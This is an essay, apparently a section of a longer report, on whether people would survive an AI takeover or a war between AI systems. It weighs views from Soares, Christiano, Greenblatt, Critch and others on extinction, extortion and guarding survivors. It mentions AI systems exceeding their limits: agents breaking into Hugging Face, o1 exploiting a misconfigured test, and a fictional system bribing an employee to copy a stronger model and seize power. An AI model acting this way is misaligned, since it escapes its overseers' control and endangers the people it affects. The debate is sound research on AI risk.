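People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in to cause extinction, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

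Most disasters become less deadly as they go on. Bombs hit cities first, and the supply of them is limited. Diseases spread poorly among people who live far apart, and soot eventually falls out of the sky. The last 1% of people are therefore much harder to kill than the first 1%, and some of them survive until the danger passes. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, forecasters in a tournament on existential risk often used this kind of argument against extinction from AI. They argued that remote communities would pose no threat to an AI system, so it might not bother to attack them.

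All of this assumes that the cause of the disaster goes away. After a war between AI systems, at least one of them would probably still be there, and it would be growing while the human survivors struggled to feed themselves. Survivors of a nuclear war between states would also be poor and hungry, but nothing would be working against them.

If that system is hostile, it does not have to kill everyone quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects and do not need to. In its example, German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The example slightly overstates the point, because a German army was also in the country. Once people have lost control, a system that wanted them dead could kill them by any method and over any length of time. RAND's isolated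 communities would then delay it by a few years at most.

RAND found that human extinction would be very difficult to cause, but this doesn't show that loss of control would be difficult too. RAND also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even a natural one.

A victorious AI might kill the survivors to stop them from building a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano, replying in the comments, considers this concern tiny for a very powerful system. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious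 trouble from people.

Christiano's answer seems right for a victor with no rivals left, which could monitor every building on Earth with a tiny share of its resources. It is less convincing during a war, when a system barely holding off an equal may be unable to spare the resources to monitor people, who could be useful to its enemy. Christiano acknowledges that a weak system might find it hard to make sure people are no threat without killing them, or might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat.

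### How industrial growth could make Earth unlivable

An indifferent victor would not look for survivors, but it could still kill them by expanding its industry. The AISafety.info explainer compares a superintelligence to a technological civilisation whose industry grows exponentially, doubling much faster than anything people are used to. An explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic runs into immunity, but a civilisation of this kind can keep growing until it runs out of matter and energy.

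Such growth could ruin the human habitat. Data centres, power plants and factories could cover the land, including the farmland, and their waste heat could scorch the surface. The builders might also take the planet apart for raw materials, or cool it to almost absolute zero because computers run more efficiently in the cold. Soares points out that a system could kill everyone without touching Earth, by surrounding the Sun with collectors and leaving the planet to freeze. Christiano thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation is more important and more plausible.

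A rough calculation shows how quickly waste heat alone could become deadly. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI-run industry starts at today's level of energy use and doubles it every month. After six months its waste heat equals about 1% of the absorbed sunlight, which is already a noticeable push on the climate. The two are equal when

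20 × 2ⁿ = 120,000

which gives n ≈ 12.5, or a little over a year. Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat into space as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. That is roughly 50°C. The oceans would delay the warming by years, but people would have no way to live through the end of it outside a cooled shelter.

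The calculation only applies if the energy comes from fuel, nuclear reactions or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground take up land but add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The result also doesn't depend much on how fast industry grows. If industry doubled every year rather than every month, it would reach the same point in twelve or thirteen years.

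The argument from growth does not contradict RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident, because the two concern different situations. RAND imagined a hostile system that had to hide a large chemical industry from human observers who could still shut it down. The argument from growth assumes people have already lost the power to shut anything down, so the system has no need to hide its industry, which is thousands of times larger than the one RAND imagined.

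### What it would cost to keep people alive

A victor without rivals would give up very little to avoid killing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this delay would reduce the resources the AI systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

The fraction is so small because the resources are mostly other galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries some of them permanently out of reach while a civilisation waits, but this takes billions of years. If the reachable resources dwindled evenly over ten billion years, or 120 billion months, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt considers this delay the main loss from keeping people alive. Food, air and living space for eight billion people hardly matter on this scale.

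Preserving Earth as a place to live would take more resources than other ways of keeping people alive, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of those available. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less. Scanning their brains and keeping them only as digital copies would take the least, which he puts at around a trillionth. A system that wanted to save people using as few resources as possible might therefore save very little of what they would recognise as their lives.

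Christiano's figures are similar. He guesses that killing people would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would slow it by closer to a month than a year. He adds that, if views like those of Soares's institute are right, the delay would be only hours or days.

All of these numbers are guesses, and the two men share many assumptions, so their agreement is not strong evidence. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". But the conclusion does not need much precision. Even if sparing people took a million times more than a billionth of the resources the victor could have, it would take only a thousandth of them. Whether a victor would give up even that much depends on its motives.

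### Why rivalry raises the price

The estimates so far treat AI systems as a single society that loses a little by waiting. In a war, each system also has to consider what the other will do while it waits. Christiano argued in 2023 that this makes conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster hardly changes the long-run total if everyone does it, but a side that grows a few days faster than its rival may get a much larger share of that total. A warring system may therefore be unable to wait, and it may also seize land, power and materials from people to win.

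Suppose two systems are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. One of them stops growing for a month to protect people, perhaps by building shelters for them. The other carries on and is twice as large at the end of the month. Out of three units of industry, the system that paused has one, so its share has fallen from a half to a third. If both then grow at the same rate, the gap never closes. More generally, if a system pauses for a time t and industry doubles every T, its share becomes

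share = 1 / (1 + 2^(t/T))

| Length of the pause | Share left if industry doubles every month | Share left if industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| 1 week | 46% | 49.7% |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 33.3% |

By pausing for a month to protect people, the first system loses a sixth of everything. A victor without rivals would have lost less than a billionth from the same pause, so rivalry makes the loss more than a hundred million times as large. This assumes the larger system leaves the smaller one alone. If the larger system uses its two-to-one advantage to attack, the one that protected people could lose everything.

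A side that pauses for three days loses less than two percentage points, even when industry doubles every month. A few days would matter as much as Christiano suggests only if industry grew even faster or a small lead decided a battle. Doubling every three days would be fast enough, because a three-day pause would then have the same effect as a month's pause in the example. Nobody knows whether machines that build machines could grow that fast.

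In this example, a victor with no rivals would protect people if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of its resources. A system still in the race would protect them without the others doing the same only if it valued their survival at more than a sixth of its resources. A system whose motive fell anywhere between those two thresholds would save people after the war but let them die during it. Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motive to keep people alive, but a thousandth would be far too small to protect them during the war.

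Now suppose that both systems pause for the same month. Each still has half of the total and has lost only the billionth or so. If both care about people even slightly, they prefer this to a race in which people die. The danger is that they fail to agree, because each then does better by growing, whatever the other does, unless it values people's survival at more than a sixth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties end up with a result they like less than one they could have had together.

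Some protections work only if both sides take part. One system can build shelters on its own, but it cannot keep the climate livable while its rival's power stations heat the planet. Even a system that cared a great deal about people would gain nothing by limiting its own waste heat if its rival refused to do the same.

The example probably overstates how much growth a system would lose by building shelters, because the system would not have to stop all growth to build them. If protecting people took only 1% of its growth for a month, its share would fall from 50% to about 49.8%. That loss is still more than a million times what a victor would give up, but a system with a moderate concern for people might accept it. Greenblatt takes a similar position. He says that his low estimates of the resources needed to keep people alive fail if several AI systems are in a massive industrial race, cannot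 coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by trying to keep people alive. If the loss were small, people might survive the race even without an agreement.

Waiting to protect people until it takes only a small share of a system's industry is risky. After ten monthly doublings, a system would have about a thousand times as much industry, so the share needed for the same shelters would be a thousandth as large. But in the waste heat calculation, ten doublings bring the heat to about a sixth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C in the long run. Protection would do the most good at the start, when it would take the largest share of the rivals' industry.

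Soares answered that he does not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources because, like Bourgon, he thinks a single system could gain a decisive advantage quickly. The winner would then soon face only the choice Greenblatt describes, whether to use a small share of its resources to keep people alive. Soares's answer mainly questions whether the conditions for Christiano's mechanism will arise, rather than the mechanism itself.

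A later comment in the same discussion gives a historical reason to doubt that two AI systems at war would be too busy with each other to harm anyone else. The colonial powers fought each other constantly, as did individuals within the conquistadors' expeditions, and they still conquered everyone else. Their fighting among themselves made little difference to the people they conquered.

### Whether anyone could stop the race

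The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar danger without a war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The post tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it. In one, automated companies trade with each other in a "production web" that no longer needs anything from companies outside it. Every board wants the others to stop, but nobody manages to reach an agreement with the rest of the world.

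Critch accepts that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He worries about the early period, when systems that pursue only power could quickly outcompete systems with any other values. Competitors that spend resources on people fall behind, and eventually only those that don't are left. The pressure to produce is enough to cause this. It does not matter much which company or system goes first, because another would take its place.

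One objection in the discussion below the post is that caring about people need not make a company less competitive. A company that serves its owners can also automate everything, join the same trade network and produce as efficiently as its competitors, then use its earnings to benefit its owners. This works well if people can wait for their share, but not if they need protection while the companies are still competing, as they would if the competition ruined the climate.

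Another reply is that the leading powers could stop the process and would have every reason to. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, China had more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than their own extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI systems were superintelligent and honest with them, they would tell the leaders that an unregulated race would kill them and everyone else. These governments are few enough for a bargain to be feasible, and rich enough to spend heavily on safety while staying ahead of smaller competitors.

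The commenter who made this argument acknowledged that it would be weaker if AI let tiny companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could block them, because there would then be too many parties to bargain with. He thought the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though they probably would not.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other this century and gradually give up control over their technology until it caused an involuntary extinction. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%. Both numbers were personal judgements, and he had lowered them over the previous three years because researchers were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

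The reply about the leading powers is strongest for wars that states fight with AI systems they control. It depends on AI advisers that do not lie to their governments or act without their knowledge, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not meet even that standard with their developers. If the systems fight for themselves, no government can stop the war, and a deal between the systems could leave people out.

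Governments with honest advisers could still fail. In another scenario from the discussion, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but worse at bargaining than everyone believes. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, like the ones Kokotajlo warns about, and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The defender of the optimistic view answered that leaders would be unlikely to hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, and that an AI system powerful enough to run a nuclear war should also be able to forecast one. His critic replied that leaders might wrongly assume a system was good at this because it did well in many other fields.

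Participants in the discussion compared the optimistic outcome to the avoidance of nuclear war and the pessimistic one to climate policy. Governments have been much better at avoiding nuclear war than at limiting climate change, probably because their leaders would soon die in a nuclear war themselves. A race that doubled industry every month would also put leaders' own lives at risk soon, but they would have only a few months to negotiate before the damage became hard to undo.

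## What use people would be to AI systems during and after a war

Protecting people would slow a warring AI system down, but at first it would need people to build and repair the chips, power stations and cables it runs on. Even a system with no concern for anyone would therefore have a reason to keep the people who do this work alive, until robots could do it instead, including making more robots.

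Nobody knows when that will be. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells five stories in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. In one, robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 private companies' robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. These dates are part of the story, not a forecast. The change could also be slow to finish, because a system whose robots do 99% of the work in a chip factory still depends on whoever does the rest.

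### While the machines still need people

The biophysicist Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), jokes that no sensible AI system would get rid of people who already build its server farms, power supplies and chip factories, mine its rare earth minerals, and are fairly cheap.

Workers like these could bargain because they could strike. Suppose again that two equal systems have industries that double every month. If a strike by power engineers stops one system from growing for a week, its share of their combined industry falls from 50% to 46%. To avoid the strike, that system should be willing to give the engineers anything worth less than those four percentage points, which would be an extraordinary wage.

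But by killing the engineers, the rival would raise its own share from 50% to 54%, gaining as much as the first system would lose. The more a workforce can demand, the more valuable it is as a target. The British Air Ministry reasoned similarly in February 1942, when it directed its bombers against the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular.

The engineers' bargaining power would probably disappear before their usefulness did. That power depends on how long the system would need to replace them. If robots could take over their work within a day, the strike would cause a loss of only about 0.6 of a percentage point. The system might also not bargain at all, because, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to pay people they can force to work.

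People would be in particular danger if one system stopped needing them before its rival did. While both systems depend on human workers, neither would gain much from starting a pandemic that would spread to its own side. Once one system has enough robots to replace its workers, the same pandemic would cripple only its rival.

Stock also describes how an AI system could get rid of people without fighting them. It would work alongside them for a century, until robots ran the factories and people had forgotten how to live without machines. Then it would switch itself off, wait while about 95% of people died within months, and start up again. Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios, and a system at war could not carry this one out, because its rival would take everything while it was off. It also could not wait a century. Human workers fall ill, change sides and die in air raids, so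 each system would try to replace its own as quickly as possible.

### What labour is worth once robots can do it

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, disputes a claim sometimes made by people who expect the worst from superintelligence, that it would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do a lot of useful work for us, and estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. We can't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle.

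Some of the services on Grace's list would be useful in a war, such as spying, sabotage and guarding buildings. Ants could also leave a house to save its owner the trouble of killing them. Similarly, the people of a town could agree to move out of an army's way, which would save the army some effort even if none of them had any skills. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably do everything people can do eventually, but she thinks people might keep a number of niche uses for a while.

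Trade can benefit both sides even if one is worse at everything, because each side can do the work for which it gives up the least. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a robot and a person can each spend a day either repairing cables or producing energy. Both need energy, the robot for its computers and the person for food and heat.

| | Repairs in a day | Units of energy in a day |
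|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

The robot is better than the person at both making repairs and producing energy. But each repair takes time in which the robot could have produced two units of energy, and the person only half a unit. If the person makes two repairs, the robot saves a fifth of a day, which it can use to produce four more units. The person could have produced only one unit in the time those repairs took. Any wage between one and four units for the two repairs makes both better off. At a wage of three, the person has three units instead of one, and the AI system that owns the robot gains one.

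Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the principle leaves open how the two sides divide the gain. It also takes for granted that the person stays alive. In the example, a day of her work is worth 4 units to the AI system. Suppose the land and energy that support her would yield 10 units a day if the system used them for itself. Even if it pays her nothing beyond her keep, it gets 4 units with her and 10 without her, so it gains 6 by taking the land and letting her die. Usefulness keeps a person alive only if

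value of her work > what the AI system could make from the resources that support her

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, argues that being able to do useful work does not guarantee survival. After cars arrived, a horse's work did not always pay for the hay it needed to live. When Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes that even the economics writer Noah Smith, who is optimistic about jobs, concedes that full employment could break down if people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. Two AI systems at war would have a use for all the energy they could get.

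Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace's essay. He argues that a sufficiently capable system would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones that need no payment. People keep cows, he says, partly because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The atoms in people's bodies would hardly matter to a system that could mine a planet, but their farmland and electricity might. In that case, his argument depends on the comparison between 4 and 10.

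The economist Matthew Barnett applied similar reasoning to the whole labour market in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He considers AI that can replace people in every kind of work. In a standard model, an economy's output depends on its technology A, its labour L and its physical capital K, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

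wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts the wage to 100^(−0.4), or about 16%, of its original level. AI workers are software, so their number could grow much faster than the number of factories and railways.

If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage recovers completely in this version of the model. It does not recover completely if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If b is 0.3 and land accounts for the other 0.1, the wage falls to 63% of its old level even when labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, and each further hundredfold increase in both reduces it by the same proportion. Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. Productivity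 growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers starved and the resulting shortage pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor. Wages could fall to the cost of an AI worker's energy, and Barnett expects that AI workers could eventually produce more than people with the same energy or less. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within a century.

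Epoch AI's analysis is about peacetime, and a war could raise or lower wages. A war would divert land and electricity to weapons, which would make food more expensive. But it would also destroy robots and the factories that make them, and a system that lost enough of these would depend on people again. Barnett's reasons for some optimism include laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and reluctance to let AI systems govern. These would mostly be weaker after a war, because all three require people to have money or power.

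### Living on property instead of wages

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it, and that they will control the wealth AI creates. The point about wealth better answers the upkeep problem, since people who own enough do not need to work. Suppose the person in the example owns two plots of land like the one that supports her. She can live on one and rent the other to the AI system for up to 10 units a day, more than twice what her labour was worth.

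Barnett now argues for this himself in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written with the co-founders of a company that aims to automate all work. They expect wages to collapse while most people become much richer from investments, rents and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. With thousands of robots for every person, even a small investment might pay for a comfortable life. People who own almost nothing could starve, although Barnett and colleagues think this risk is small in rich democracies, which have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century.

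This is a good reply to the claim that people without jobs must be poor, but a weaker one to the danger of war, because Qatar's citizens also control the police, the courts and the army. After a war between AI systems, the AI workforce would have the weapons. Barnett accepts in his Epoch AI article that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Factories and data centres would also be obvious targets, and their shareholders would lose income if they were destroyed. The reply works best if the AI systems on people's side win and still obey them. Otherwise, it depends on whether the peace includes property rights for people.

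### Soldiers and political allies

People would probably stop being useful as soldiers fairly early. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a war between states, human operators first command drones remotely, but no operator can coordinate tens of millions of them, so armies hand almost all control to AI. The machines keep fighting even as the people in each country die out.

Political allies could be useful for longer, because they can give an AI system things that do not depend on skill. In the taxonomy's story about AI systems with their own intentions, the law bars the most capable systems from acting in public without human consent. These systems run companies anyway, through human employees who carry out their instructions. The employees are useful only because people still enforce the law, and many of them know that robots could do their jobs if it were legal.

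A system that makes content for a social media company bribes and frightens an employee of an AI firm into giving it a copy of a more capable system. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of people, but fewer than half, accept them as a new government, and a global war breaks out between these people and everyone else. Much of humanity dies in the fighting, and the systems' side wins.

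Life is pleasant for the survivors at first. The systems keep them entertained, and many fall in love with AI companions whose purpose is to prevent further conflict. Meanwhile, the systems build enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate security matters. Once the systems no longer need people, they start using the living world, including humans, as building material and fuel for new machines.

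Critch and Tsimerman offer this as one possibility, and it is not evidence that a war would end this way. It assumes that the systems do not care about people at all and would not spare them even if doing so took very little effort. But it shows why survivors should not take good treatment as a sign that they are safe. Systems that treat people well only because they need them or want to avoid trouble have no reason to continue once neither is true.

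An AI system's human allies would therefore face the commitment problem that Fearon describes. They would have the most bargaining power while the system needed them, and they would know that it could break its promises later. They would do better to demand something early that keeps its value, such as control over part of the system's power supply, than to accept a promise of good treatment after the victory.

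### Knowledge and scientific interest

Early in a war, people would know many things that nobody has written down, such as how to restart an old power station or who a general trusts. AI systems could learn most of this by asking or watching, so they probably wouldn't need people for it for long.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the hope that human judgement would stay useful because it differs from a machine's. Its counterexample is chess, where a person working with a program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. A superintelligence that wanted more varied advice could design many different AI minds, which could be more diverse than people and use less energy.

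Scientific curiosity could give AI systems a longer-lasting reason to keep people. In the comments on Soares's post, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, mentions trade and science as possible reasons for a system to keep people even if it does not care about them. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI system would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But people's scientific use ends once the system has the information it needs. Research may never require more than a few living people, and the aliens might accept recordings.

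### Hostages

People could also be useful to an AI system because its enemy cares about them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of how such a threat works. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Paying is much cheaper for Bob than losing everything. If Alice always carries out her threat when he refuses, she profits on average as long as he pays with a probability q for which

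1,000 × q > 500 × (1 − q)

This is true if he pays more than a third of the time. If pressing the button cost her only $5, she would profit even if he paid just 1% of the time. Killing the people of an undefended city might cost a superintelligence very little, so it could be worth making such threats even against an opponent who nearly always refuses. (Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button, so she needs some way to bind herself in advance. AI systems may be able to do this by editing their own code.)

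If one AI system cares about a group of people, a rival system can gain by threatening them. Suppose systems A and B are dividing resources worth 1 in total, and A minds the deaths of these people as much as losing 0.2. B can threaten to kill them unless A gives up another 0.15. If A believes the threat, it does better to give up the 0.15. If A did not care about these people, B would gain nothing by threatening them and might leave them alone.

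A's concern also gives it a reason to defend and rescue people, so being valued by one side is not always bad for them. Being valued is most dangerous when A cares enough about people that B threatens them, but not enough to give in, or when A has committed itself never to give in and B doesn't find out in time. Greenblatt warns in his notes for Redwood Research that such threats could lead to outcomes worse than death. The hostages might suffer for as long as B thought A could still give in.

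People could serve as shields too. If B cares about civilians and A does not, A can put its data centres under large cities, so that B must choose between holding back and killing the people it wants to protect. Robots cannot replace people in either role. People would remain useful in this way for as long as a rival cares about them, which could be long after they stop being useful as workers.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) proposes redirecting such threats by giving an AI agent an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from burning money. An opponent can then threaten to burn its own money instead of hurting the person the agent works for. The agent has to care about both threats equally, so that the opponent loses nothing by switching to the harmless one. If the bargaining fails, the opponent burns the money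 instead of harming the person.

In a war between AI systems, A might adopt the goal of protecting its spare batteries from B, so that B would threaten those instead of cities. This would not stop the extortion, because A would still hand over resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an earlier account of the method, notes this limitation. B also has to believe that A really cares about the batteries. The Center's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains why this is difficult. An observer learns what an agent values mostly from what it does, and A would not want to waste effort on protecting batteries. If B sees A spend years defending cities and do nothing for batteries, it will threaten the cities.

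### People as possible builders of a rival

People could also be dangerous to a victor because, as Soares warns, they could build another superintelligence. Survivors might not need to start from scratch, because the losing system could have left copies of itself with its human allies. Those allies would then be the greatest human threat to the victor.

Soares expects that people would try to get around any monitoring. Shulman replies that guarding them would take far less than a trillionth of the victor's resources, since several superintelligent police officers for each person would use little energy compared with that person's own body.

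A rough calculation supports his claim. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts. If each person's guards also use 100 watts in total, guarding everyone takes another 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. A victor that collected most of the Sun's energy would need only a negligible share of it to guard everyone.

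The same guards would use about 4% of all the energy people use today. That would be a substantial burden for a system that had just won a war and had roughly today's industry. After ten monthly doublings of that industry, the share would be about 0.004%. Even early on, the victor could use less energy by guarding chip factories and large power stations instead of people. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so a victor that controlled these facilities could ignore most villages.

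Shulman's reply is therefore a good argument against killing people to prevent a new rival, at least after the first months, but a much weaker argument for leaving them free. A victor worried about human engineers could let everyone live but forbid them computers, large power supplies and any research it did not understand.

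## Why a victor with no use for people might still spare them

A victor that can guard everyone with a negligible share of its energy does not have to kill people. But once its robots do all the work and its rivals are gone, it also gains nothing practical by keeping people alive. They then survive only if the victor wants them to, or if it expects someone else to reward it for sparing them.

### Why a low price is not a motive

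Some optimists argue that space is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies with a comparison to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is

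$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

Arnault would never miss $77, but a stranger cannot expect him to give it away for that reason. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random in gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

The comparison refutes only the argument from the size of space. It does not show that a superintelligence will have no interest in people, just as it does not show that Arnault never gives to charity. Yudkowsky says that he could spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted one, even though he is not a billionaire. The small share of resources needed to spare people matters only to a victor that already has some reason to want them alive. Greenblatt and Christiano both think that sparing people would take less than a billionth of what a victor could eventually have, so even a very weak reason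 could be enough.

Yudkowsky doubts that the victor would settle for a few gigawatts rather than surround the Sun, because companies want systems that keep trying. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a badly configured part of the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done. A system that has just won a war is even less likely to be content with little, unless it fought only to defend itself.

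### Concern left over from training

Christiano thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will care slightly about people. In an exchange with Soares, he defined kindness as caring at least a little about the wishes of weaker beings that actually exist. He thinks people would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting such beings' wishes. That is over a thousand times the share a victor would need to give up to spare people, and this kindness evolved without anyone deliberately trying to produce it.

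He also argues that a mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If it has n independent preferences, and each has a probability q of involving concern for weaker beings, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a victor has a thousand independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of favoring human survival, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But if all the preferences have the same few causes, the chance could be close to 0.1%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI systems.

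Training might also make AI systems more likely to care about people. Developers reward these systems for being helpful, train them to imitate people (many of whom are kind), and expect them to at least appear kind. Christiano sees no reason why these pressures should produce less kindness than the ones that shaped people.

Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a long series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who their relatives were, and used empathy to predict each other. AI systems have a different history, so he expects almost none of them to be kind. Christiano replies that a list of separate causes suggests kindness is easy to produce, because other minds would have their own causes for it. This is a good reply to anyone who puts the probability of kind AI near zero, but it does much less to show that the probability is high, since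 humanity is only one example.

Soares's main objection is that most kinds of concern an AI system could have for people would not give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He accepts that they would have such a chance if a system devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But a system that granted every wish might leave only the most careful people alive and well. It would also have to decide what a baby's preferences are, and whether satisfying them means letting the baby grow up.

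In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples. An AI system might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might put everyone's digitised brain in a simulated world and leave them alone, letting the first person to master that world become its permanent dictator.

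They also argue that preferences distort each other. People who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agonising deaths, and an AI system that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit its tastes. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings that understand friendship. So even if sparing people takes few resources, that does not protect them if the victor can use the same resources for something it likes slightly better, such as an altered copy of them.

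These examples make a comfortable future look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence for extinction, because many of them still include living people. They mostly suggest that a slightly kind victor would keep a controlled population instead of letting people govern themselves. Soares himself guesses that people would end up dead, because most kinds of concern, taken to the extreme, leave no place for actual humans. The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent.

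"A little" concern can also mean two quite different things. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagines an AI system that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would cost it as much as losing eight million stars, so the reader concludes that it would slow its expansion to keep them alive. But David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. With roughly 100 billion stars in a galaxy, that is 300 billion stars a year. The system would be willing to wait

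8,000,000 / 300,000,000,000 of a year ≈ 14 minutes

A fixed penalty for each death therefore gives people little protection against a victor that wants the whole universe. A willingness to give up a fixed share of everything would protect them much better. If Ord is right that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable resources, a victor willing to give up a billionth of them could accept a delay of five years, far longer than the month or so that Greenblatt thinks protecting people would take.

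### What present models show

Researchers can estimate how much today's language models value people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out which set of values best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

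The model gave some value to all of these lives, as Christiano would expect. But presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted it to value a Japanese person ten times as much as an American, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about unintended values of this kind.

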